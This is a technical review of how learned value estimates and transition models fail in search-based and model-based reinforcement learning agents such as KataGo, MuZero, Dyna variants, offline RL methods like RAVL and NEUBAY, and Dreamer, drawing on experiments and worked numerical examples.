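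Chess endgames allow a more precise check because databases called tablebases record the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces. A researcher can therefore measure a program's errors without relying on a stronger program's evaluations. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) used tablebases to count the wrong moves of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in the style of AlphaZero, in endgames with three and four pieces. They tested a medium-strength and a strong version, each with the policy network alone and with full tree search. Haque's (2021) thesis of the same title, a longer version of the study, adds five-piece endgames.

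Such checks can expose errors that tournament results hide. *Analysing KataGo* (2024), which compares KataGo with an exact solver on Go endgame puzzles, recounts Romein and Bal's study of the board game Awari. A database of perfect play showed that the top programs, Marvin and Softwari, chose a correct move in only 82 and 87 percent of cases, although experts had assumed they were almost perfect. Awari's rules are exact, so these mistakes also came from evaluation or limited search. A program can apparently be the best in its field and still misjudge many ordinary positions if its opponents don't punish the mistakes.

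### Whether more search would repair the value

A search that followed every line to the end of the game would need no value estimate, so in principle any failure in a game with exact rules comes from searching too little. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, so programs have to stop searching early and rely on the network's value estimates.

In the cyclic attack, increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million visits, a factor of more than 2,400, lowered the adversary's win rate from 97.3 to 72 percent. Part of the reason may be that the same network directs the search. Take MuZero's selection formula with $c$ = 1, and suppose that the current favourite has a value of 0.99 while the only saving move has a prior of 0.001 and starts with a value of 0. The saving move gets its first visit only when

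$$0.001\,\sqrt{N} > 0.99$$

which takes about 980,000 simulations. If the value network then misjudges the resulting position too, the search still has little reason to return to it. KataGo's formula differs in its details, but it also spends most of its visits on moves that its network favours.

Search works better against value errors that show up within a few moves. KataGo's developer describes the gift attack as a mistake that becomes visible within two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring of stones. In the defence experiments, the new cyclic adversary's win rate also fell from 81 to 4 percent when KataGo's search increased from 512 to 4,096 visits.

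KataGo's opening books for nine-by-nine Go store the results of months of analysis. KataGo's book site describes one variation where the program's normal value estimates had a blind spot, which the longer search found and corrected. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most lines considered draws stayed stable when the book grew by about 70 percent. But some other evaluations changed a lot, so even the earlier long search had left errors. Wu had also found that search with the ordinary network wasn't good enough for making the books, and spent months training a network specifically for the small board.

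More search can even make the agent perform worse, as it did in the new Minipacman mazes. The claim that enough search corrects the value estimate is therefore true only in the limit of unlimited search. When the agent's time is limited, how much search is enough depends on the value estimate and the prior.

### Separating value errors from policy errors

Errors in the value and the prior are hard to tell apart because they often occur together. In KataGo, the same network produces both, so a poor internal representation of a ring can distort both. KataGo's developer found that the gift attack exploits a blind spot in the prior as well as the value. The prior leads the search to the losing move, and the value estimate is not low enough for the search to reject it.

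There is some reason to expect the value estimate to be weaker than the policy prior. Wu notes in the Go Magic interview that a game of self-play gives feedback on many moves but only one final result. The part of the network that predicts the winner therefore learns more slowly and from noisier data. KataGo's training compensates by playing more games and training the prior on fewer positions from each. However, a network that learns slowly need not generalize worse once it has enough data.

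KataGo's win estimates provide more direct evidence. A 99 percent chance of winning in a lost position is an error of the value network, whatever moves the prior recommends. But KataGo learns its values from games against itself, and if both players overlook the danger to a ring of stones, the side that should lose may still win. The 99 percent could then be a fairly accurate prediction for self-play and wrong only against an opponent who knows how to attack the ring. In that case, the error would come from both a change of opponent and extrapolation to an unfamiliar shape.

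The same complication affects the claim that KataGo's dynamics are exact. The rules determine which position follows a move, but not which move the opponent will choose. KataGo uses its policy network to predict the opponent's replies. To one player, the opponent is part of the environment, so KataGo's model of the environment is partly learned. A long enough search would consider every reply, but a search of normal length may neglect the attacker's best moves.

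Researchers could use tablebases for a cleaner test, replacing Leela's value estimates with exact results while keeping its prior, then replacing the prior while keeping the values, with the same amount of search each time. Haque and colleagues compared the policy network alone with the full program, which shows how many of the prior's mistakes search can correct, but not how many of the remaining mistakes come from the value. Breadth-first search in MuZero is closer to this test because it removes the prior and leaves the value as the only learned part. It shows that the value was unreliable without the prior to guide the search, but not that the value was unreliable on the states MuZero normally searches.

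### Adapting the guidance while the rules stay fixed

If the learned guidance is at fault, retraining it should help even when the simulator doesn't change. Wu tried this on problem 120 by starting KataGo's training games from the problem's position instead of an empty board. After about half a week, the program began to find moves that were missing from the analyses Wu had seen. Volunteers continued the training for months and studied the results by hand. According to the Go Magic interview, by February 2022 they had a main line of 205 moves that ends with White one point ahead.

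The rules of Go were the same throughout, so the improvement came from the network. Training changed the values and the prior together, so the experiment doesn't show which had been the main obstacle. This repair also takes a lot of training, because it adapts the network to a single problem.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies a similar idea to mathematics. It searches for proofs in the formal language Lean, whose checker verifies every step. For a hard problem, it can generate many variants and continue training on them before returning to the original. This training changes the network that guides the search but not the checker's rules. The exact checker prevents AlphaProof from accepting an invalid proof, but the search can still miss a valid one if the network directs it to the wrong steps.

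## False values learned from model-generated states

An agent in the Dyna family can learn false values from its own model's predictions, whereas AlphaZero and KataGo learn their values from finished games.

### How a simulated value reaches a real state

In each simulated update, a Dyna agent draws a state $s$ from its stored experience and picks an action $a$. The model predicts a reward $\hat r$ and a next state $\hat s'$, and the agent then updates the value of the action:

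$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,[\,\hat r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(\hat s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

The update changes the value of a real state $s$ using a target that contains the value of a simulated state $\hat s'$. Real experience can correct the value of $\hat s'$ if the agent can visit that state. Otherwise, the value depends on the network's initialization and how the network generalizes.

Suppose the model predicts that an action leads to a state X, which never occurs in reality. The untrained value of X is 10, γ is 0.9 and the predicted reward is 0, so the target for the action's value is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The best alternative is truly worth 5, so the agent prefers the action. However often it takes that action, it never reaches X, so no real experience of X corrects its value of 10.

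Real attempts lower the action's own score, but simulated updates can raise it again. Sample code in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes ten simulated updates for every real one, and according to the book, an incorrect stored transition may reinforce a wrong value many times. Suppose the action really leads to a worthless state, η is 0.1, and all ten simulated updates concern this action. Its score then settles into a cycle between about 7.7 and 8.5, always above 5. A model that stores transitions in a table would stop predicting X after one real attempt, but a neural network may keep predicting X because it generalizes from similar states.

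The mistake started in the transition model, and the predicted reward of 0 may have been correct. But the mistake did harm only because the untrained value of X was high. If that value had been 0, the agent would have chosen the better alternative.

### The Hallucinated Value Hypothesis

In *Hallucinating Value*, Jafferjee, Imani and colleagues (2020) define "hallucinated states" as states that a model generates but that don't exist in the environment. Their Hallucinated Value Hypothesis is that updating the values of real states towards the values of simulated states produces misleading action values, which harm the policy. A single wrong prediction is enough to cause this, even in a short rollout.

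They tested the hypothesis by comparing four variants of Dyna. The model runs either forward, predicting the next state, or backward, predicting a possible previous state. The agent uses either one-step updates, which bootstrap from the next state, or multi-step updates, which add up several rewards and bootstrap from the state at the end of the sequence.

| Variant | State whose value changes | State whose value is in the target | Can a real state learn from a simulated one? |
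|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, one-step | Latest state of the rollout, which is real at first | Next simulated state | Yes |
| Forward, multi-step | Real starting state | Last simulated state | Yes |
| Backward, one-step | Newly simulated earlier state | The state that follows it | Yes, after more than one backward step |
| Backward, multi-step | Newly simulated earlier state | Real state at the end of the sequence | No |

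The backward one-step variant is vulnerable because a simulated state can coincide with a real one. From a real cell beside a wall, the model may step backward into the wall and then backward again to the same cell. The update then moves that cell's value towards the value of a cell inside the wall. This can't happen if the model takes only one backward step, so Jafferjee and colleagues also tested that version.

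The forward one-step variant can partly correct its false values. A longer rollout may pass through a hallucinated state and return to real ones, which gives the hallucinated state a more sensible value. The agent may follow the false value for a long time before this happens.

### BorderWorld and three benchmarks

BorderWorld is a 42-by-42 grid with a goal in the centre and a border of cells that the agent can't reach. Reaching the goal earns 1 and every other move earns 0. Jafferjee and colleagues gave the agents a model that was wrong only in predicting that they could step into the border and move around there. They set all initial values to 1, so a border cell looked as good as a cell next to the goal. With γ = 0.9, for example, a cell 20 moves from the goal has a true value of about 0.14, while a step into the border would have an estimated value of 0.9.

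The results are averages over 30 runs of 250,000 steps each. The three variants that can learn from simulated values earned some reward early on but then plateaued. After 100,000 steps, they had high values for real cells near the border, where there was no reward. The multi-step and single-step backward variants earned much more than these three. Q-learning makes the same real updates without a model and didn't fail this way, so the simulated updates must have caused the failure.

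Jafferjee and colleagues designed BorderWorld to produce this problem, so they also tested the variants on CartPole (balancing a pole), Puddle World (navigation) and the game Catcher. For these tasks, the models were neural networks trained on 100,000 real steps, and the value estimates started from random weights instead of high values. The three vulnerable variants learned worse than Q-learning in Catcher and Puddle World, but in CartPole only the forward multi-step variant did. The backward multi-step variant performed best on all three tasks.

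Training the model further every 32 steps during learning changed some of the results but not the general pattern. Jafferjee and colleagues point out that a falsely low value keeps the agent away from the place where the model is wrong, so the model never receives the data that would correct it. Further training can correct errors that produce falsely high values, because those values attract the agent to the places where the model needs data.

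The benchmark evidence is weaker than the BorderWorld evidence. The version with one backward step never updates a real state towards a simulated one, yet it did worse than Q-learning in Puddle World, possibly because it spreads reward information too slowly. Forward and backward models can also make different errors. For example, several states may lead to the same next state, so a backward model may predict the wrong previous state. The researchers also inferred the role of hallucinated values from which variants did badly, without counting how many predicted states were impossible.

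### Agents that fail with exact dynamics

If impossible states were the only problem, a perfect model would solve it. Sims, Lu and colleagues tested this in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), using D4RL, a benchmark in which agents learn to control simulated robots from fixed datasets. The methods they studied apply MBPO's procedure to a fixed dataset, starting short rollouts from recorded states. To protect the agent from model errors, these methods subtract a penalty wherever the model is uncertain.

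Sims and colleagues retrained the agents with the true simulator in place of the learned model. A true simulator has no uncertainty, so every penalty becomes zero and all these methods become the same algorithm, which is why one set of results covers them all. The table shows results for MOBILE, the strongest existing method of this kind in their comparison, and for RAVL, their own method. A score of 100 corresponds to expert performance.

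| Robot and dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
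| Walker2d, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With the true dynamics, MOBILE's score fell from 115.2 to 7.7 on Walker2d medium-expert and from 112.6 to 6.1 on Hopper medium-expert. The score barely changed on two of the three HalfCheetah datasets. Sims and colleagues write that existing methods "completely fail", which fits Walker2d but is too strong for HalfCheetah.

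Substituting the exact dynamics also removed the penalty, so the dynamics themselves may not have harmed the agents. When Sims and colleagues kept the learned model and removed only the penalty, the agents also performed poorly on Walker2d medium-expert, and their action values grew exponentially. The penalty must therefore have been preventing some failure that an exact model doesn't fix.

### States at the edge of reach

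Sims and colleagues trace this failure to the short rollouts. An edge-of-reach state is one that some policy can reach at the last step of a rollout but no policy can reach earlier. The rollout ends at such a state, so the agent never simulates an action from it, and training never updates its value directly. The targets for other states still use that value.

For example, suppose all the recorded states are at cell 0 of a long corridor, the agent moves one cell per step, and each rollout lasts three steps. The agent can try actions in cells 0, 1 and 2, but it can reach cell 3 only at the end. If the untrained value of cell 3 is 10 and γ is 0.9, cell 2 learns a value of 9, cell 1 learns 8.1 and cell 0 learns 7.29, even if there is no reward anywhere in the corridor. In general, an error of ε at the end of a $k$-step rollout contributes an error of

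$$\gamma^{k-t}\,\epsilon$$

to the value at step $t$. With γ = 0.99, 95 percent of the error reaches the start of a five-step rollout.

If the agent stored its values in a table, the false value of cell 3 would stay at 10. With a neural network, the false value can grow, because updating cell 2 also changes the prediction for cell 3. Suppose the network always values cell 3 at 1.2 times the value of cell 2. Each round of updates then multiplies the value of cell 2 by 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08, so a value that starts at 1 exceeds ten billion after about 300 rounds. The policy makes this worse by choosing the actions with the highest estimates, which leads the agent towards overrated states.

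Sims and colleagues reproduced the failure in a simple environment where the agent moves on a plane. The transitions and rewards were exact, and training differed from the ordinary setup only in using rollouts of 10 steps instead of 30. Performance improved for about 25 passes of training. The policy then began to direct the agent toward states and actions it had never tried, and after about 160 passes the agent reached the edge-of-reach states. The values then grew without limit and performance collapsed. The final policy moved the agent toward an arbitrary state at the edge, regardless of the reward.

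Sims and colleagues then repeated the training but supplied the correct values only at the edge-of-reach states. This affected only 0.4 percent of the states over the course of training and restored success. Because the dynamics and rewards were exact before and after, this oracle substitution isolates the value estimate. It doesn't prove that edge-of-reach states caused the collapse on D4RL, where they had no correct values to supply.

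### Why reward exploitation doesn't explain the collapse

Sims and colleagues checked the rewards on D4RL and ruled out another possible explanation for the exploding values, that the agent finds places where the model predicts rewards that are far too high. In other experiments, though, wrong rewards have caused MBPO to collapse.

With γ = 0.99, a constant reward leads to a value 100 times as large. The action values rose above 10¹⁰, so the rewards would have had to be around 10⁸. The average reward per step was actually below 10, and it was never higher than in the real environment:

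| Dataset | Average reward in the model | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| Hopper, mixed | 2.37 | 2.44 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Even a constant reward of 10 would justify a value of only 1,000, so the rest must come from bootstrapping. Smaller reward errors can't explain values this large, though they may still have affected which actions the agents preferred.

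### Pessimism about values

RAVL, short for Reach-Aware Value Learning, replaces the penalty for an uncertain model with caution about uncertain values. It trains several value networks, usually ten, and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target for each network:

$$Q^n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_i Q^i(s',\pi(s'))$$

Here $\pi(s')$ is the action that the policy chooses in the next state. Where the networks have had plenty of training, their estimates tend to be close, so taking the minimum changes little. They have not been trained directly on edge-of-reach states, so their estimates there vary widely and the minimum is low. For example, if the estimates for a familiar state range from 4.9 to 5.1, the agent uses 4.9. If the estimates for an edge-of-reach state range from −3 to 12, it uses −3, and the policy no longer learns to steer toward that state. RAVL also trains the networks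 to differ, so that they don't all make the same mistake.

In the simple environment, RAVL worked about as well as supplying the correct values. On D4RL, its scores stayed high with the true dynamics, although the Walker2d medium-expert score fell from 115.5 to 103.5. The comparison favours RAVL somewhat, because Sims and colleagues adjusted one of its settings for the true dynamics, while the corresponding setting in the older methods has no effect once the penalty is zero.

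The older penalties may have worked by accident, according to the paper that introduced RAVL. A model tends to be uncertain far from the dataset, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. Consistent with this, the penalty of an earlier method, MOPO, correlated with the disagreement between RAVL's value networks, but only at 0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets. The penalties may therefore have suppressed many of the bad values without identifying them precisely.

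Sims and colleagues also caution that the models for the main D4RL tasks are highly accurate, and that with worse models, errors in the dynamics could matter at least as much as edge-of-reach states. On a separate benchmark with camera images, they kept the penalty for model uncertainty and added RAVL. The average score rose only from 35.5 to 37.6, with large variation between runs.

### Impossible states and states that training never updates

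Hallucinated states and edge-of-reach states damage the value estimate through the same update, but for different reasons. A hallucinated state doesn't exist and comes from an error in the transition model, so a perfect model would remove the failure. A perfect model would still generate edge-of-reach states, which can be real, and their values would stay wrong because the rollouts end there.

An agent that can act in the environment may eventually visit a real state and correct its false value, but it can never visit an impossible state generated by the model. An agent limited to a fixed dataset can't visit either to correct its value. A longer rollout can give the agent time to try actions from an edge-of-reach state, so that the state is no longer edge-of-reach, but with an imperfect model it also creates more opportunities to enter an impossible state.

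The edge-of-reach results are therefore evidence that the value estimate can fail first in the causal sense, even when the dynamics and rewards are exact. However, the designers had shortened the rollouts because they expected the learned transition model to be inaccurate, so errors in that model can contribute indirectly to a value failure by influencing how training is designed.

### Longer rollouts as a remedy

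*Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025) describes rollout length as a trade-off between two kinds of error. Short rollouts rely on many bootstrapped updates, whose biases add up over a long task, while long rollouts accumulate errors in the dynamics.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* extends the edge-of-reach analysis and proposes long rollouts as a solution. Longer rollouts discount the uncertain final value more. With γ = 0.99, its weight in the target falls from 95 percent after 5 steps to 53 percent after 64 and 0.6 percent after 512. The paper's algorithm, NEUBAY, does not penalize the agent for uncertainty. It trains 100 models, uses one of them for each rollout, and stops the rollout when their predictions of the next step differ too much. The limit is normally the largest difference across the dataset, and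 many rollouts last between 64 and 512 steps.

Lowering the limit shortened the rollouts and reduced the average score on 12 D4RL datasets:

| Share of dataset steps within the disagreement limit | Average score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80.1 |
| 99.9% | 69.6 |
| 99% | 45.1 |
| 90% | 22.5 |

In the runs that collapsed, the estimated values were far higher than the agents' actual returns. This supports the bootstrapping explanation, although the other settings were chosen for the longest rollouts, which may have made the shorter ones look worse.

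Long rollouts don't always replace pessimism. On Hopper medium, adding a penalty for model uncertainty raised NEUBAY's score from 54.2 to 105.8. In mazes for a four-legged robot, NEUBAY averaged 28.8, while the best other model-based method averaged 64.9. These mazes involve physical contact that is hard to model, and the datasets cover few of the possible paths.

Long rollouts helped NEUBAY's agents, whereas Palenicek and colleagues found that rollouts beyond five steps did not help even with exact dynamics. The difference may come from how the agents were trained. Palenicek's agents kept collecting real experience, and their value estimates were already about right on average. NEUBAY's agents trained only on a fixed dataset, so they had no new experience to correct an inflated value.

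### Model data that corrects values

Simulated data can also correct the value estimate. In *MAD-TD*, Voelcker, Hussing and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn from both new experience and old records. Suppose an agent used to turn left at a junction, but its new policy is to turn right. To update the state before the junction, the agent needs the value of turning right, but its records contain only left turns.

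Voelcker and colleagues measured this problem while a model-free agent learned to make a simulated dog walk. They held out 5 percent of its real steps for testing. They also reset the simulator to the states in those steps and took the action the current policy would choose. The value error was larger on the held-out steps than on the training steps, and larger still for the current policy's actions. Overestimation increased when the agent made more updates per real step.

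MAD-TD replaces 5 percent of each training batch with simulated steps. Each one starts from a recorded state and uses the current policy's action and the model's prediction of the reward and next state. This closed the gap between the value errors on held-out steps and on the current policy's actions, and it eliminated the overestimation early in training. On the dog tasks, performance had stagnated or declined because of more updates per real step, but with the simulated steps it improved or stayed stable.

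In a control experiment, simulating random actions instead of the policy's lowered performance almost to the level without simulated data, which suggests that the choice of actions was essential. Smaller models helped less, so the benefit also depended on how well the model predicted. The simulated steps also made the value estimate less sensitive to small changes in the action, which leaves the policy fewer false peaks to exploit.

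MAD-TD combines a forward model with one-step updates, which is risky according to the Hallucinated Value Hypothesis. The two results are compatible because they involve different errors. At the junction, the value of turning right is a guess until the model supplies a target for it. The target can also be wrong, but it helps if its error is smaller than the guess's. In the example with state X, the model instead replaced a reasonable value with a much worse one. MAD-TD also limits the harm from wrong targets by taking 95 percent of its training data from real experience, and its model learns to predict next states that have the right value as well as the right features.

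Voelcker and colleagues also expect the model to generalize better than the value estimate because the policy constantly searches for actions with high estimated values, so it tends to find the value network's overestimates. It doesn't search for the model's prediction errors as directly. This argument is strongest when simulated data plays a small part in training, because a policy trained mostly in a model can learn to exploit the model's errors.

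Resetting the networks barely improved MAD-TD, while BRO, a model-free algorithm, couldn't perform reliably without resets. Voelcker and colleagues suggest that wrong values for untried actions are a major cause of the instability that resets reduce. They found no evidence of primacy bias, another possible cause, in MAD-TD on these tasks, but they don't rule it out in other environments.

MAD-TD still needs a sufficiently accurate model, and it generates data only from states that earlier policies visited. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes the same restriction to visited states in Dyna agents generally and notes that it can limit how well they generalize to unfamiliar conditions.

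## Transition models that fail away from familiar behaviour

MAD-TD needs a transition model that can predict the results of actions missing from the agent's records. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested how well MuZero's model does this. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, and saved each agent's networks at several stages of training. In all three environments, the same action in the same state always has the same result.

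### Errors on unlikely action sequences

He and colleagues started from states that the agent had reached, gave the model a sequence of $h$ actions, and compared the predicted rewards $\hat r$ with the rewards $r$ that those actions really earn:

$$\left|\,\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k} - \sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k \hat r_{t+k}\,\right|$$

The value network doesn't affect this error. But the error can come from a wrong hidden state or a wrong reward prediction, so the measure can't distinguish a failure of the dynamics from a failure of the reward predictor.

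For actions the agent itself would choose, the error was close to zero over short sequences and grew with sequence length. The longest sequences had 10 actions in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths used to train MuZero. The model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected its training data.

The researchers then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. In all three environments, the error was higher for less likely sequences. This pattern seemed clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's choices became more predictable.

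For example, suppose an agent with two actions picks its favourite with probability 0.9 at every step. It picks the favourite eight times in a row 43 percent of the time, and the other action eight times in a row once in 100 million tries. The training data will contain practically no examples of the second sequence, but a search that treats all actions alike simulates both sequences equally often.

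No sensible agent would choose most of these unlikely sequences, so errors on them might not matter. He and colleagues therefore also used the model from one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies to earn different rewards. With 50-step sequences, the errors were much larger and the mismatch between models and policies was clearer.

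If a model can't recognize that a better policy is better, searching more deeply in it won't help the agent find that policy.

### Search without the value network

Prediction errors matter only if they change decisions, so He and colleagues also measured how well the agents played. MuZero's full search scored substantially higher than the policy prior alone throughout training, but the value network, as well as the model, could have contributed to this gain. To remove the value network's contribution, they replaced its estimate at each leaf of the search tree with a random rollout, in which the search simulates random actions from the leaf and adds up the rewards. The planning horizon was 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout.

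In some tests they also replaced the policy prior with a uniform one, which gives every action the same initial weight, and called this free search. They ran each version in both MuZero's learned model and the true environment.

Free search in the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout but had some success in Cart Pole after enough training. Free search in the true model did far better, and in Cart Pole it reached a higher score with fewer simulations.

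The learned model was more useful when the search kept MuZero's policy prior. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, planning with enough simulations beat the prior alone, but the gain was small compared with the gain from planning in the true model. In Breakout, more simulations helped, but planning never beat the prior alone.

To see why the prior helped, He and colleagues examined the trajectories that the search simulated in Cart Pole after 2,000 training steps. The model's prediction error was smaller on trajectories simulated with the prior than on those simulated with uniform weights. The prior mainly saves time in AlphaZero, where the model is exact, but in MuZero it also keeps the search where the model is accurate. They speculate that MuZero's model may contribute more by helping the network represent values and policies than by finding better actions.

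### Why the two MuZero studies don't conflict

The tests in which Hamrick and colleagues gave MuZero a true simulator pointed to the value estimate, whereas the experiments by He and colleagues point to the model. The results are compatible because each study removed a different source of error:

| Search | Learned parts still in use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hamrick and colleagues: normal search in the simulator | Value estimate, policy prior | Median gain of about 2 points |
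| Hamrick and colleagues: breadth-first search in the simulator | Value estimate | Collapse |
| He and colleagues: free search in the learned model | Dynamics, reward predictor | Complete failure in two of three environments |
| He and colleagues: free search in the true model | None | Far better than in the learned model |

The breadth-first search used exact dynamics and rewards, so errors in the value estimate must have contributed to the collapse. The free search had no value network, so the gap between the learned and the true model must come from the learned dynamics or rewards. The value estimate and the learned model can both be unreliable for actions that the agent rarely takes. MuZero's normal search hides both weaknesses because the prior directs it to familiar actions. This also helps explain why replacing only the model helped so little in the normal search.

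The two studies can't show which weakness is greater because they used different games, kinds of search and amounts of training. A random rollout is also a component swap rather than an oracle substitution, because it estimates the return of random play instead of the agent's true value. But search with random rollouts did well in the true model, so the rollouts can't be the whole reason it failed in the learned one.

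However, this was a harsh test of the learned model. Random rollouts consist mostly of actions that the agent wouldn't choose, and the planning horizon in Lunar Lander was 128 steps, although training had run the model only 10 steps ahead. MuZero never uses its model this way in normal play. A fairer comparison would use the same agents and search method throughout, replacing the dynamics in one test and the values in another.

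### What MuZero's model had to learn

MuZero's training doesn't require an accurate model of the whole environment. Its loss covers only actions that the agent took, and proper value equivalence allows the model to be wrong about policies outside the chosen set. The training objective therefore partly explains the errors on unlikely sequences, but it doesn't explain the errors on the agent's own behaviour, which the model was supposed to predict.

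He and colleagues don't extend their conclusions to models that learn from additional targets, such as the next observation or the next hidden state. They suggest that these models may generalize better when data are scarce, because each step gives them more to learn from, but they didn't test this.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* also remarks that training a model only on value targets does not push the model to stay accurate once the policy drifts. The remark appears in its discussion of *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025), but that paper concerns a different problem. It calls MuZero's loss "uncalibrated" for stochastic models, which assign probabilities to several possible next states. Minimizing an uncalibrated loss can select a wrong model even when the data cover every state and action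 well and the correct model is available.

For example, suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with probability 0.6 and to a state worth 0 otherwise, so the expected value is 6. Training draws one next state from the model and another from the environment, and squares the difference between their values. A correct model has an average loss of

$$0.6\times 40 + 0.4\times 60 = 48$$

because predicting the good state costs 40 on average and predicting the bad one costs 60. A model that always predicts the good state has a loss of only 40. Training therefore prefers the wrong model, which puts the expected value at 10 instead of 6. In general, the loss adds the variance of the model's predicted values to the error it is meant to measure, and so favours models that are too certain.

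Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues correct the model's loss by drawing several predictions, estimating this variance and subtracting it. Even with the correction, MuZero's loss isn't suitable for learning the value of each state, so they recommend a separate loss for that. In small, randomly generated environments with a fixed policy and the true reward function, their corrected loss reliably gave the lowest value error, except when the transitions were nearly deterministic. It also clearly improved a MuZero-style agent's performance when controlling simulated humanoids, but had less effect with simulated dogs.

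These tests show how errors in the dynamics can distort values when the reward is exact, but they don't involve distribution shift. The loss is also calibrated for deterministic models, which MuZero normally uses, so miscalibration can't explain the results of He and colleagues. The remark about policy drift is the survey's own inference. The finding that MuZero's early models evaluate later policies inaccurately is better evidence for it.

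### Dreamer under changed physics

Dreamer's model has to reconstruct its observations, so it must learn much more about the environment than MuZero's. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization*, Röder, Benad and colleagues (2025) tested variants of DreamerV3 under physical conditions outside their training range. The tasks included Ball-in-Cup, in which the agent swings a ball on a string into a cup, and Walker, in which it controls a two-legged robot. The reward function stayed the same throughout.

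In both tasks, gravity varied between 4.9 and 14.7 m/s² during training, and the tests went as low as 0.98 and as high as 19.6. The researchers also varied the length of the string in Ball-in-Cup and the strength of the motors in Walker. They compared four types of agent:

- Dreamer-DR is the ordinary agent, trained under varied conditions without any information about them.
- cRSSM-S and cRSSM-D receive the true physical parameters. The S version feeds them only to the encoder, and the D version feeds them to other parts of the agent as well.
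- DALI has an additional network that infers the conditions from recent observations and actions. This network learns by predicting the next observation.

Inside the training range, the agents scored 0.92 to 0.95 on Ball-in-Cup and 0.94 to 0.97 on Walker. The table shows their scores under conditions outside that range. The DALI scores are from the version that did best on Ball-in-Cup.

| Agent | Ball-in-Cup, numerical input | Ball-in-Cup, images | Walker, numerical input |
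|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-DR | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| cRSSM-S | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.70 |
| cRSSM-D | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.75 |
| DALI | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.78 |

The agents' scores dropped a lot even with a model that predicts observations. On Ball-in-Cup with numerical input, DALI scored 0.37 in the table, but 0.68 when only one of the two parameters was outside the training range. Röder and colleagues attribute the higher Walker scores to less extreme test conditions.

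Telling the agent the true gravity and string length helped only a little in Ball-in-Cup, so missing information can't be the main problem. An agent can be given the correct gravity, such as 19.6, without having learned how to act under it. Röder and colleagues suggest that agents given the true parameters overfit to the values they saw in training. On Walker with images, however, cRSSM-S, which receives the true parameters, scored 0.78 outside the training range, slightly more than DALI.

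Only the physics changed, but the generalization tests measured only returns, so they can't show whether the transition model caused these drops. Because Dreamer acts directly from its policy, the immediate cause must be the hidden state, which the transition model helps to produce, or the policy that takes it as input. The policy was trained only in imagined versions of the training conditions, so it might have failed even with a correct hidden state. Some of the extreme conditions may also make the task harder for any agent.

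Another experiment examined the transition model more directly. DALI describes the physical conditions with eight numbers, and Röder and colleagues changed one at a time and compared the imagined trajectories before and after. Changing the most influential number made the imagined ball hang higher and swing faster, as it would on a shorter string under stronger gravity. The model had apparently learned something general about pendulum motion. However, the researchers judged only whether the changes were physically plausible and did not test whether the predictions were accurate at gravities outside the training range.

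### Dynamics error measured on its own

Researchers can check whether the dynamics themselves fail by testing a transition model's predictions without a policy, reward predictor or value estimate. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) does this in 11 simulated robot environments. It tests models on new steps from an expert policy and on steps from policies that differ increasingly from it, with random actions as the most distant case. None of the shifted data is used to build or adjust the models.

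The study mainly tests whether a model can detect when it is in an unfamiliar situation. It estimates the uncertainty of each prediction using a group of slightly altered copies of one trained network. The main measure is the chance that a random-action step gets a higher uncertainty than an expert step, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average over the 11 environments was 0.92, compared with 0.51 for SCOD, an earlier method, on the same networks.

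In a separate set of runs, the result was at least 0.98 for the robots Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper but only 0.34 for Humanoid. On Humanoid, the model was therefore usually more confident about the unfamiliar steps than about the familiar ones. An agent that relies on uncertainty to avoid its model's mistakes would be misled there. These figures show whether a model can detect a shift, but they give little information about how much its errors would reduce the agent's reward.

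*Neural Motion Simulator* (2025) presents MoSim, one of the models in the SmallWorlds comparison. Policies trained inside MoSim improved at first but got worse later in training, a decline the paper attributes to distribution shift. The researchers then estimated how common each simulated step was in MoSim's training data and reduced the reward for uncommon steps. With this change, the policy for the Cheetah robot no longer declined and exceeded its previous best score.

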